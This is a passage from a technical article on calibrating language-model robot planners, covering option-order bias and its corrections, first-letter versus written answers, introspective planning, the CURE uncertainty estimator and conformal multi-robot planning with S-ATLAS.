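| Metal bowl is A, plastic bowl is B | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.42 |

With the threshold of 0.34 from the KnowNo example, the robot would act without asking whichever order the options were in, but it would heat the plastic bowl in one order and the metal bowl in the other. If it used the averages, both bowls would pass the threshold, so it would ask.

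The average of 0.58 is below 0.60 because averaging probabilities moves the result towards 0.5. Averaging their logarithms and then rescaling cancels the preference exactly. For two options, this means taking the square root of the product of the odds, $\sqrt{4.5 \times 0.5} = 1.5$, which gives 0.60.

For longer lists, the usual method is to rotate the options so that each one appears under every letter once. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, did this with two small models on 1,200 questions with four options. Averaging over four rotations raised Qwen3 0.6B's accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% and Qwen3 1.7B's from 67.4% to 71.2%. In a version of the smaller model compressed to 4 bits per weight, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

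Rotation doesn't remove every order effect. Khan and colleagues also averaged over the four rotations of the reversed list, and the two averages gave different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one, compared with 42% and 28% for single orders. One reason may be that rotation keeps most options next to the same neighbours.

### Estimating the preference once

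Zheng and colleagues also developed a cheaper correction called PriDe. It assumes that the option probability is proportional to a product,

$$q_i \propto b_i \times c_i,$$

where $b_i$ is the model's preference for letter $i$ and $c_i$ is the probability that the option at that letter would have without any preference.

To estimate $b_i$, the program runs a small share of the questions, such as 5%, in every rotation and averages the logarithms of each letter's probabilities over the rotations. Each option has had each letter once, so the options contribute equally to every letter's average, and the remaining differences come from the letters. In the bowl example, A has probabilities of 0.82 and 0.67, while B has 0.18 and 0.33. Their geometric means are about 0.74 and 0.25. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give a preference of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

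Each remaining question needs only one model call. The program divides each letter's probability by the estimated preference for that letter and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the first order, $0.82/0.75 = 1.09$ and $0.18/0.25 = 0.73$ (calculated from unrounded values), which rescale to 0.60 and 0.40. The method needs no labelled answers. The estimates carried over reasonably well between exam subjects, though Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the preference again when the kind of question changes.

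PriDe works this well only if the preference is the same for every question. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested PriDe with 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and also measured the flip rate, the share of questions for which the chosen option changes when the options rotate. On lists with more than two options, PriDe made the answers less concentrated on particular letters, reducing the average gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter for the right answer from 16.7 to 9.6 points, but it barely changed the flip rate.

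A second method presents the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities for each option. This reduced the accuracy gap to 8.2 points and eliminated about a third of the flips. Applying PriDe before this method reduced the gap to 5.3 points. But reversal only cancels a preference between letters that swap places, such as A and E in a list of five. The option at C stays in the middle, so a preference for C remains.

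More stable answers weren't always right. Multiplying the probabilities from the two orders raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also increased the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation by 6.2 points.

### Order effects in newer models

The strongest current models seem to have less position bias than small ones. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about videos. Phi-3.5, a small model, chose the first of six options 4.3 percentage points too often and the last 7.5 points too rarely. GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse had no measurable preference for the first option, but they still chose the last one too rarely. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomised the order of five responses to military crises, and Claude chose the first response 22.1% of the time and the second 18.8%. These differences from an even 20% share are small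 but clear in a sample of 29,580 answers.

These tests count choices, so they may miss changes in probability. A model that chooses the plastic bowl in every order could still give it a probability of 0.95 in one order and 0.60 in another. A robot might act in the first case and ask in the second.

Order matters most when the options are close. Ok and colleagues found that the gap between the top two probabilities predicted well which answers would flip, with a median AUROC of 0.85. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software agents that choose between two tools. When the tools had identical descriptions, two small OpenAI models chose the first tool 72 percentage points more often than the second. For the smaller model, the difference fell to zero when only one tool could handle the request.

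A bias toward one option's letter is harmless when the robot is choosing between two identical bowls, and it may even spare the user a question. It is dangerous when the request is ambiguous, because the letter can make one of two equally likely options probable enough for the robot to act without asking.

Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably remove bias. It reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias on MMLU only from 5.5 to 4.5 points. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on economic choices. Position bias grew in all four when they explained their reasoning first, and in Qwen3 8B it also changed direction.

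Shuffling and averaging can't correct a preference for an option's content. PaLM-2L's bias towards the top drawer would favour "put the Coke in the top drawer" whether it was labelled A, B or C. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) measured how often models could pick the right answer to a legal question from the options alone. Averaging over all four positions of the right answer changed the results by at most 0.022, so the models were using clues in the wording.

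Agreement between orders is weak evidence that an answer is right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) examined questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every order. Several measures of confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.89 on these questions, although accuracy was 4% to 7%.

### When the first letter and the written answer differ

A chat-tuned model may begin its reply with "Sure" or a refusal instead of an option letter. A program can still rank the letters by their probabilities at the start of the reply, but the top letter may not be the answer the model goes on to write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the top letter with the written answer in six chat-tuned models, using a trained classifier to identify the choice in each written reply.

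Even when an MMLU prompt asked for only a single letter, the option letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer in 51.4% of cases for Llama 2 7B, 13.2% for Llama 2 70B and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B. Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 34.9% when scored by that letter and 41.0% when scored by the written answer. On survey questions about public issues, its mismatch rate reached 66.2%, partly because it often refused to answer.

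A sample question in the prompt could increase the model's bias toward one letter. When the sample ended with "Answer: C", C was Llama 2 70B's most probable first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt had an instruction to start with a letter instead of a sample. The developer of a planner should therefore vary the correct letter across any worked examples.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, that chat-tuned models are more consistent than their first-letter probabilities suggest. They shuffled the options repeatedly and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if the answer never changes. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 when they took the answer from the first-letter probabilities and 0.68 when they took it from the written response. For Mistral 7B, which usually started its response with the letter as asked, both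 were 0.52. In the two models whose written answer differed from the first-letter choice more than half the time, the written answers were less biased than even first-letter choices corrected with PriDe.

Newer models usually follow the requested format better than these old ones, but *Scoring the Wrong Question* found a related failure in three Qwen3 models. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, with five numbers to choose from. In one case, Qwen3 4B gave nearly all its probability to the letter A and about five trillionths to the five numbers combined. Rescaling the numbers' probabilities to sum to 1 hid this. Across the three models, the forecasts were no better than chance at predicting which questions a reader would get right (AUROC 0.49). Starting the model's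 reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUROC to 0.62.

A planner that uses option probabilities can't switch to reading the model's written answer, because that answer comes without them. The planner's developer can start the model's reply with words such as "The correct option is", check that the option letters get most of the probability, and compare the most probable letter with the written answer on a sample of cases.

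### The space before the letter

In Llama 3.1, "D" and "D" with a space in front are different tokens. If a prompt ends with "Answer:", a program can either add a space after the colon and read the probabilities of the bare letters, or leave the space out and read the probabilities of the letters with a space in front. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two methods in 15 open models on MMLU.

| Model | Accuracy, space in prompt | Accuracy, space with letter | ECE, space in prompt | ECE, space with letter |
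|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 61.5% | 63.9% | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 56.3% | 58.0% | 0.074 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat-tuned | 57.4% | 57.8% | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat-tuned | 82.3% | 82.6% | 0.039 | 0.049 |

Tokenizing the answer letter together with the space before it raised accuracy in all 15 models, though only slightly in some. The largest gain was more than 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag. It also reduced the ECE in most models, but it did little for the chat-tuned ones, so it can't undo the overconfidence that comes from chat training. Joining the space and letter probably helps because "Answer: D" is normally tokenized that way in ordinary text, so the model has rarely seen a separate space before a bare letter.

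The position of the question mattered far more for Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy fell from 63.9% to 48.0% when the options came before the question. A planner's prompt should probably describe the scene and the request before listing the options.

### Does listing alternatives improve calibration?

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on factual questions with and without answer options. The options were the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini. With the options, GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, rose from 35.1% to 73.4%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037.

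Chhikara used the confidence that each model reported with its answer, not its option probability, so this is not direct evidence for multiple-choice planning. The improvement also came mostly from higher accuracy, because the options made the questions much easier while the models' confidence hardly changed. With free answers, GPT-4o mini got 8.5% of the SimpleQA questions right and had an ECE of 0.750. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 83%. With options, its accuracy was 47.4% and its ECE was 0.320, which implies an average confidence of about 79% on the same assumption.

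On TriviaQA, an easier set, GPT-4o's ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083 when the prompt included answer options. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because overconfidence alone can't raise ECE above the error rate, which was only 4.5%. GPT-4o must also have been underconfident on some answers.

Listing the options also made models less likely to leave a question unanswered. Gemma 2 9B gave no real answer to 33.3% of the SimpleQA questions without options, and to 1.8% with them. This is a risk for a planner, because the list it makes may not contain a right action. The 2022 Anthropic test is still the best evidence that showing a model the options improves the probabilities it gives them.

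### Shuffling and averaging in a planner

KnowNo shuffles the options once per decision. Over many decisions, each kind of action gets each letter about equally often, so the planner's bias towards certain letters doesn't systematically favour any kind of action. The calibration examples are shuffled the same way, so the coverage guarantee still holds. But each decision uses only one order, so the bias fully affects that decision's probabilities. The resulting noise can lead to larger prediction sets and more questions. This may have happened with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards D and E.

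The table shows the cost of each method for a list of five options, not counting the call that writes the list.

| Method | Model calls per decision | Order effects that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | The full letter preference in each decision |
| PriDe | 1, after a one-time estimate | Preferences that vary between decisions |
| One order and its reverse | 2 | A preference for C, or for outer over inner letters |
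| Five rotations | 5 | Effects of which options are neighbours |
| Every order | 120 | Almost none |

Estimating the model's letter preferences with PriDe, using 20 examples in five rotations, would take 100 calls, but only has to be done once. Averaging over five rotations for every decision means that a task with three decisions needs 15 calls instead of three, and calibrating on 400 single decisions needs 2,000. The calls don't depend on one another, so a program can run them at the same time, and the delay may grow much less than the computation. Zheng and colleagues found that averaging makes the probabilities much flatter, so switching to it requires a new calibration.

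A compromise that uses fewer calls is to start with one order and run the others only if the top two options are close, since most flips occur there. The calibration has to follow the same rule. This would still miss some cases, such as the bowl example, where the letter preference alone turned odds of 1.5 to 1 into 4.5 to 1. Four extra calls seem worth making before a step that could start a fire.

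## Introspective planning: explaining the options before choosing

Averaging over several orderings of the options makes a planner's probabilities steadier, but it doesn't help the planner work out which options fit the request. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) have the model write a short explanation of the options before it picks a letter. They also argue that a robot can have a good success rate and help rate and still ask the wrong questions.

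A high success rate can mislead. Suppose a person asks for a soda, and the prediction set contains a Coke, a Sprite and an apple. The robot asks which one the person wants, the person picks the Coke, and the trial counts as a success even though the robot also offered an apple. A low help rate can mislead too, because a good planner should ask more often when more of its instructions are ambiguous.

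### Measuring bad questions and bad actions

Liang and colleagues therefore add several measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overask rate | Share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot asks | The person says "Bring me a Coke" and the robot asks "The Coke or the Pepsi?" |
| Overstep rate | Share of the robot's unassisted choices that are wrong or overconfident | The robot picks the top drawer without asking, but the person meant the bottom one |
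| Exact set rate | Share of prediction sets that contain all the valid options and nothing else | Coke and Sprite for "that soda" |
| Non-compliant contamination | Share of prediction sets with an option that doesn't fit the request | Coke, Sprite and apple for "that soda" |
| Unsafe contamination | Share of prediction sets with a potentially unsafe option | Plastic bowl and metal bowl for the microwave |

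The overstep rate seems to include lucky guesses on ambiguous requests, because in one test a planner failed on 6 of 200 tasks but overstepped on about 11.

### From worked explanations to a prediction set

The method has five steps:

1. A person marks the valid options for 400 tasks. In one of the paper's examples, an orange soda, a Pepsi and an apple are on the counter, and the request is "Put that drink in the top drawer." Putting either drink in the top drawer is valid.
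2. The language model receives each task with the marked answers and explains why they are valid. Here it writes that "that drink" could mean either one. A program stores the explanation with an embedding of the instruction, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. For a new request, the program retrieves the three stored tasks with the most similar instructions.
4. With these as examples, the model lists options for the new scene and explains which ones fit the request and are safe.
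5. A final prompt shows the scene, the request, the options and the explanation, and asks for a single letter. The program reads the option probabilities and keeps the options that pass the conformal threshold, as in KnowNo.

The model writes the explanations, so the person only has to mark the answers. The model is more likely to write a sound explanation when it is given the answers first. The search for examples compares only the instructions, so "put the bowl in the microwave" retrieves the same examples whether the counter holds one bowl or three.

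The threshold has to come from tasks that went through the same steps. Liang and colleagues describe 400 "calibration or training" examples for their basic test, so it is unclear whether the stored tasks and the calibration tasks overlap. A developer should keep them apart. If the system retrieved a calibration task's own worked answer, the model would give the right option an unrealistically high probability, and the threshold would be too high.

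Liang and colleagues also tested a version called direct prediction, in which the model writes the letters of all the valid options after its explanation, as in Prompt Set. This version uses no option probabilities and has no statistical guarantee.

Given the request to put "the bowl" in the microwave, the model generates an explanation that the request is ambiguous but that microwaves aren't designed for metal, and then chooses the plastic bowl. In the safety test, the plastic bowl is the only right answer, so a robot that asks which bowl to use is overasking.

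### Results with and without option probabilities

The main test, Safe Mobile Manipulation, extends KnowNo's office kitchen with trays, pans, clothes, electronics and an oven. In one task, the request is to bake cookies, and the counter has a glass, a metal and a plastic tray. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results on 200 tasks, in percent. The conformal methods had a target success rate of 85%.

| Method | Success | Help | Overask | Overstep | Exact set | Non-compliant | Unsafe |
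|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 37.5 | 51.0 | 7.0 |
| Prompt Set | 82.5 | 63.0 | 3.8 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Prompt Set with reasoning | 87.5 | 67.0 | 10.3 | 30.8 | 79.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | 88.0 | 65.0 | 2.6 | 26.1 | 81.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Auto-CoT | 85.5 | 62.5 | 1.3 | 37.3 | 77.5 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 58.0 | 27.5 | 3.0 |
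| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 93.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Retrieval-Q-CoT also retrieves similar examples, but the model wrote their explanations without knowing the right answers. Auto-CoT groups the tasks and takes examples from different groups to cover a wide range of tasks.

KnowNo came close to its target but asked for help on about half of the unambiguous tasks. Adding explanations cut this overask rate from 51.3% to 6.4% at a similar success rate. The robot would have done something unsafe without asking on 1.0% of tasks with KnowNo and 1.5% with the conformal version of introspective planning, a difference of one task.

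Direct prediction did far better than the conformal version, and so did simpler prompting on some measures. Prompt Set, which did worst in KnowNo's tests with vague positions, had an exact set rate of 73.5%, compared with 58.0% for introspective planning with option probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo was evidently better at listing the valid options than at spreading probability over their letters.

One likely reason is that the model must answer the final prompt with a single letter even when its explanation names two valid options. If it then gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.10 and the threshold is 0.15, only the first enters the set and the robot acts without asking. The conformal target is also met as long as the set contains the option the person wanted in 85% of cases, even if it leaves out other valid options.

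Liang and colleagues tried to fix this by asking the model about whole combinations, such as "A and D", and reading the probability that each combination contained exactly the valid options. Five options give 31 combinations. The prediction sets were usually too cautious, and the single-letter version worked better.

The other combinations of model and test show the same pattern. GPT-3.5 here is OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and the ordinary tasks are based on KnowNo's kitchen setting. Each cell lists the help rate, overask rate and exact set rate, in percent.

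| Model and tasks | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ordinary | 74.5 / 61.9 / 25.0 | 59.5 / 11.1 / 51.5 | 69.0 / 3.2 / 78.5 |
| GPT-3.5, safety | 94.0 / 88.5 / 10.0 | 71.5 / 9.0 / 51.0 | 69.0 / 0.0 / 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, ordinary | 72.0 / 47.6 / 37.0 | 60.5 / 3.2 / 53.5 | 68.5 / 3.2 / 94.5 |

The overask rates imply that 63 of the 200 ordinary tasks were unambiguous. With GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo therefore asked 144 questions, 30 about unambiguous tasks and 114 about ambiguous ones. Introspective planning with conformal prediction asked 121, 2 about unambiguous tasks and 119 about ambiguous ones, so it was better at asking only when a task was ambiguous.

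Introspective planning didn't reduce the number of bad unassisted choices, though, as expected when conformal prediction holds both methods to the same success rate. On the same tasks, KnowNo acted alone 56 times and overstepped in 21 of them, while introspective planning acted alone 79 times and overstepped in 20. The overstep rate fell from 37.5% to 25.3% because the robot acted alone more often. With GPT-3.5, both methods overstepped about 30 times on the ordinary tasks. On the safety tasks, KnowNo asked for help so often that it overstepped only about 3 times, compared with about 15 for introspective planning.

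### Why the worked examples matter

Having the model explain itself isn't enough. On a test with only safety-critical requests, adding reasoning to Prompt Set lowered GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 55% to 47% and raised unsafe contamination from 31% to 54%. Introspective planning with direct prediction succeeded in 93% of cases, with 6% unsafe contamination. KnowNo succeeded in 83%, but 64% of its prediction sets contained an unsafe option, so a person who answers its question carelessly could choose something unsafe, such as the metal bowl.

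Retrieval alone isn't enough either. On the ordinary tasks, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 73.0% of cases with Retrieval-Q-CoT and 77.0% with Prompt Set. Liang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to misleading explanations that the model wrote without human-marked answers. Direct prediction with introspective planning reached 92.0%.

The worked examples come from the same kinds of scenes and requests as the test, so the model may also learn the benchmark's conventions from them, such as which requests count as ambiguous. Learning such conventions is useful in a household with stable habits, but it could make the gains look larger than they would be elsewhere. About 100 examples were enough for the ordinary tasks, and more than 200 added little even on the safety tasks. Liang and colleagues put the cost of introspective planning on the ordinary tasks with GPT-4 Turbo at $9.80, compared with $4.80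 for KnowNo.

### Clear, ambiguous and new instructions

Liang and colleagues also tested the planners on 200 unambiguous instructions, 200 ambiguous ones, and 100 with new scenes and requests. The table gives the success and help rates in percent.

| Model and method | Only unambiguous | Only ambiguous | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, KnowNo | 90.5 / 67.0 | 84.5 / 86.5 | 80.0 / 86.0 |
| GPT-3.5, introspective, direct | 91.0 / 14.5 | 94.0 / 97.5 | 88.0 / 70.0 |
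| GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo | 95.0 / 36.5 | 93.5 / 85.5 | 85.0 / 61.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, introspective, direct | 98.5 / 1.0 | 98.5 / 90.5 | 92.0 / 65.0 |

With direct prediction, GPT-4 Turbo asked for clarification on 1% of the unambiguous instructions and 90.5% of the ambiguous ones, which is close to ideal. Its exact set rate fell from 94.5% on the ordinary tasks to 84.0% on new scenes, where its success rate was barely better than Auto-CoT's 91.5%.

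The tests don't include the conformal version of introspective planning, so they give little evidence about whether the conformal guarantee holds when conditions change. KnowNo with GPT-3.5 reached 80.0% on new instructions, below its 85% target. But it had reached only 83.0% on the ordinary tasks, so with 100 new instructions the drop could easily be due to chance.

The results for the unambiguous and ambiguous sets are also hard to interpret. KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 95.0% of cases on the unambiguous set and 93.5% on the ambiguous set, but only 83.0% on the ordinary tasks, which mix both kinds. If ambiguity were the only difference between the sets, the result on the mixture should have been around 94%.

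Introspective planning may be more vulnerable than KnowNo to changing conditions. If a new request resembles none of the stored tasks, the retrieved examples fit it badly, and the explanation is probably worse than those in the calibration set. The option probabilities then come from a different distribution, so the old threshold no longer guarantees the target success rate.

### What the probability measures after an explanation

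Once the model has written an explanation, the option probability depends on that text as well as on the task. If $k$ is an explanation the model might write, the overall probability of a letter is

$$P(\text{letter} \mid \text{task}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{task}) \, P(\text{letter} \mid \text{task}, k),$$

but the program reads only the last factor, for a single $k$.

Suppose the person asks for "the bowl that is safe to heat", and the model is uncertain whether that means the glass bowl or the melamine one. It would write an explanation favouring glass 60% of the time and one favouring melamine 40% of the time. After either explanation, it assigns the favoured bowl a probability of 0.98. The overall probability of glass is $0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.02 \approx 0.60$, but the robot uses only one explanation, so it gets 0.98 for one of the bowls and acts without asking. Liang and colleagues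 generate text at a temperature of 0, so running the planner again would normally produce the same explanation and not reveal the uncertainty. A developer could instead sample several explanations at a higher temperature and average the probabilities, though this requires extra calls to the model.

*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) measured how reasoning changes the probability of the chosen letter. Seven models answered the MMLU questions with a letter alone and then again after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning raised their confidence, more for wrong answers than for right ones. The ECE rose in five models, for example from 0.11 to 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-4o it fell from 0.13 to 0.11, but GPT-4o's accuracy had also changed. On questions where a model chose the same option both times, the ECE rose in all seven, including GPT-4o (from 0.07 to 0.09).

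A model can become more confident in an answer after writing an explanation that contradicts it. When asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, one model wrote that bradycardia is a symptom and then chose bradycardia. The answer was correct, and the model's confidence in it was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered without reasoning.

An explanation can also preserve uncertainty. If it treats both the orange soda and the Pepsi as possible meanings of "that drink", it can lead the model to split its probability between them. The probabilities then mostly measure how clearly the explanation points to one option, along with any preference the model has for a particular letter when the explanation points to two. Conformal prediction can't distinguish a confident wrong explanation from a confident right one.

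### Estimating ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately

Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate different sources of uncertainty separately. Their method, CURE, starts after the planner has chosen a plan. A Llama model reads the instruction, the scene and the plan, and CURE takes the model's internal activations at the last token as a numerical summary of the task. From this summary, it computes three quantities:

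- Ambiguity, $A$, runs from 0 for a clear request to 1 for an ambiguous one. A small neural network estimates it after training on labelled tasks. A slower version asks a language model which objects and places fit the request, and sets $A$ to 1 if there are several.
- Expected success, $p$, is the estimated chance that the plan will work. The same small network learns it from clear tasks only.
- Unfamiliarity, $D$, comes from a pair of networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on known tasks. The second network's outputs tend to be further off on tasks unlike those it was trained on, and the distance between the two outputs is $D$.

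With the weights that Yin and colleagues chose, the combined uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - (1 - 0.6A)\,p + 30D.$$

Llama 3.3 70B wrote the plans in the kitchen test. Yin and colleagues measured how well each method's uncertainty identified the plans that would fail, on a scale where 0 is no better than asking for help at random and 1 means asking about exactly the tasks the robot would get wrong. KnowNo, measured by the probability of its top option, scored 0.395. CURE scored 0.534, or 0.547 with the slower ambiguity check. Without the unfamiliarity term, CURE scored 0.483. In a test with coloured blocks and bowls on a table, CURE scored 0.732 and KnowNo scored 0.351.

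Introspective planning scored only 0.005 in the kitchen, and its confidence barely correlated with success (0.03). Yin and colleagues suggest this may be because its initial success rate was high, which left few failures to detect. The result also fits the problem with explanations, because confidences that are nearly all close to 1 can't separate good plans from bad ones.

CURE did better than KnowNo, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Yin and colleagues trained CURE on labelled tasks like those in the tests and tuned its weights in the kitchen setting, while KnowNo's option probabilities needed no training. CURE also has to be retrained for each new set of tasks, and its output isn't calibrated, so $U = 0.3$ doesn't mean a 30% chance of failure.

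The final formula also loses the distinction between ambiguity and unfamiliarity that CURE was designed to make. Suppose a plan has an expected success of 0.9. If the request is ambiguous but familiar, with $A = 1$ and $D = 0.002$, then $U = 1 - 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.70$. If the request is clear but unfamiliar, with $A = 0$ and $D = 0.02$, then $U = 1 - 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.70$. The two cases call for different responses, so the robot needs the separate estimates of $A$ and $D$ to choose the right one.

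Even those are imperfect proxies for the planner's knowledge. $D$ measures how far a task is from CURE's training tasks, but a language model may have learned that glass is safe to heat even if none of those tasks involved heating glass.

### Can one probability separate ambiguity from ignorance?

A single option probability can't separate ambiguity from difficulty, since either can produce a split of 0.5 and 0.5. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, credits what appears to be introspective planning with separating them. But Liang and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish between types of uncertainty, and that this could lead to unsafe behaviour in critical systems. Their stored examples may contribute to this. The model was given the right answers when it wrote each one, so the examples can show it how to describe an ambiguous request but not how to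 say that it doesn't know something.

Models often don't split their probability between options when a task is ambiguous. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with a clear and an ambiguous version, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug" when there is also a glass one. KnowNo's prediction set was larger for the ambiguous version in only 16% of pairs with GPT-4, 27% with GPT-3.5 and 40% with Llama 3 8B. GPT-4's 16% is low, although even a perfect planner wouldn't reach 100%, because only 42% of the ambiguous tasks depended on the person's preferences, and common sense or safety could settle the rest.

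Models that answer in free text have the same weakness. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions in three versions: with one right answer, with several, and with a crucial detail missing. When there were several right answers, the models' uncertainty rose even if they answered correctly. When a detail was missing, the models usually picked one interpretation and answered on that basis, with less uncertainty than on questions they got wrong. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that standard uncertainty estimates work well on unambiguous questions but do little better than chance on ambiguous ones.

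So a robot needs another way to detect ambiguity. Any such method depends on what people count as ambiguous, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out about an earlier robot planner. CURE's slower check is a simple option because it only asks a language model which objects and places fit the request. In the kitchen test, its yes-or-no result correlated with success at 0.433, compared with 0.336 for KnowNo's top option probability. If several objects fit and the difference matters, the robot can ask the person which one they mean. If only one interpretation fits but the option probabilities are still split, the planner probably lacks some knowledge, which the robot should look for before acting.

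## Longer missions and models trained to choose among listed actions

The kitchen robots in these tests made only a few decisions per request. A team of robots putting away groceries may make dozens, and one wrong decision can make the mission fail. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends KnowNo to such teams with a planner called S-ATLAS.

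### A fixed list of actions

In S-ATLAS, a program, not the language model, lists the options by combining the robots' skills with the known objects and places. The tests, in a household simulator, had 12 objects and five skills (going somewhere, grabbing an object, putting it down, opening a door and staying idle), which gave 28 possible actions. The program queries the model once per action to score it, as SayCan does, whereas KnowNo reads the probabilities of all the option letters in one pass.

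With a fixed list, the model can't invent an action that the robots have no skill for, and the right action is always on the list if the developer foresaw it. This matters for teams, because a model that writes its own options often fails to include a valid one. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four options at each step, each assigning an action to every robot, the list contained a valid option in 95% of steps for one robot, 85% for two, 48% for three and 20% for ten. Asking for six, eight or ten options hardly helped a team of three. Even 95% is low for a long mission, because if the misses are independent, every list in a ten-step mission contains a valid option only 60% of the time.

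A drawback is that the list is long and grows with every new object and skill, and Wang and colleagues observed that longer lists tend to increase help rates. The developer also has to anticipate everything the mission might need. If someone spills milk and the robots have no wiping skill, the model can still only choose from the list. Some listed actions may also be impossible at a given moment, such as grabbing a bottle from a closed fridge.

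### Choosing in turn

At each time step, the robots choose one after another. The first robot's model reads the mission, the objects and all earlier actions, and picks an action. The program then adds this choice to the second robot's prompt, and so on. Three robots therefore need three choices, each from a list of 28 actions. A single model choosing for all three at once would have to pick from $28^3 = 21{,}952$ combinations, and for 15 robots the number is about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

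The mission-level guarantee uses KnowNo's lowest-score rule across robots as well as time steps. As before, it assumes that the robots carry out every action successfully and that people answer correctly.

If a robot's prediction set contains several actions, the robots can first try choosing again in a different order. In one mission, a water bottle was inside a closed fridge, and robot 1's set contained both going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When robot 2 chose first, its set contained only going to the fridge, which is correct because the door has to be opened first. Changing the order resolved the uncertainty in two of the five missions that Wang and colleagues tried. If the uncertainty remains, a person sees the uncertain robot's set and either picks an acceptable action or stops the mission.

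Wang and colleagues argue that trying another order preserves the guarantee, because the calibration missions can also vary the order. That argument seems incomplete, because the team keeps an order that produced confident choices, and a model can be confidently wrong. If each of two orders misses the right action in 10% of one-step missions, a team that picks between them could miss it in up to 20%. The main tests didn't use reordering, so they don't show whether the guarantee holds with it.

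### How certain each decision has to be

If a mission has $T$ decisions and misses are independent, the right action has to be in the set at each decision with probability

$$c = (1-\epsilon)^{1/T}$$

for the whole mission to succeed at the target rate $1-\epsilon$. The table applies this to missions of ten time steps with a 90% target. Its last column assumes that robots ask for help with 4.44% of decisions, the rate that Wang and colleagues measured with GPT-3.5.

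| Robots | Decisions | Coverage needed per decision | Expected questions per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 98.95% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 99.65% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 99.89% | 4.4 |
| 15 | 150 | 99.93% | 6.7 |

A help rate that looks very low per decision can therefore still mean several interruptions per mission.

The rates come from 110 missions that pool teams of 1, 3, 10 and 15 robots, with up to ten objects to move. With GPT-3.5, 94.6% of plans were right at a target of 90%, and 96.6% at a target of 95%. The help rate was 4.4% of decisions at the lower target and 8.1% at the higher one. Help rates were higher with weaker models, at 8.9% and 15.6% for Llama 3 8B and 25% and 40% for Llama 2 7B. These rates are kept down by some easy decisions. For example, the ten-robot teams had at most eight objects to move, so at least one robot could remain idle throughout.

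Wang and colleagues drew 30 new calibration missions for every test mission, which is possible in a simulator but not in a home. If one set of 30 were reused with a 90% target, coverage would depend on which set was drawn, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. KnowNo's stricter rule for a reused set would need more examples.

Choosing each robot's action in turn also reduced the help rate compared with choosing for the whole team at once. Wang and colleagues could test this only with two robots, on 20 missions. At a target of 90%, the help rate with Llama 2 7B was 29% in turn and 88% jointly. With Llama 3 8B, it was 8% in turn and 30% jointly. A joint question settles two robots' actions, but the in-turn rates for S-ATLAS would still be lower if they were doubled. Planning took 3 to 4 minutes in turn and 23 to 24 minutes jointly.

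### Training for smaller prediction sets

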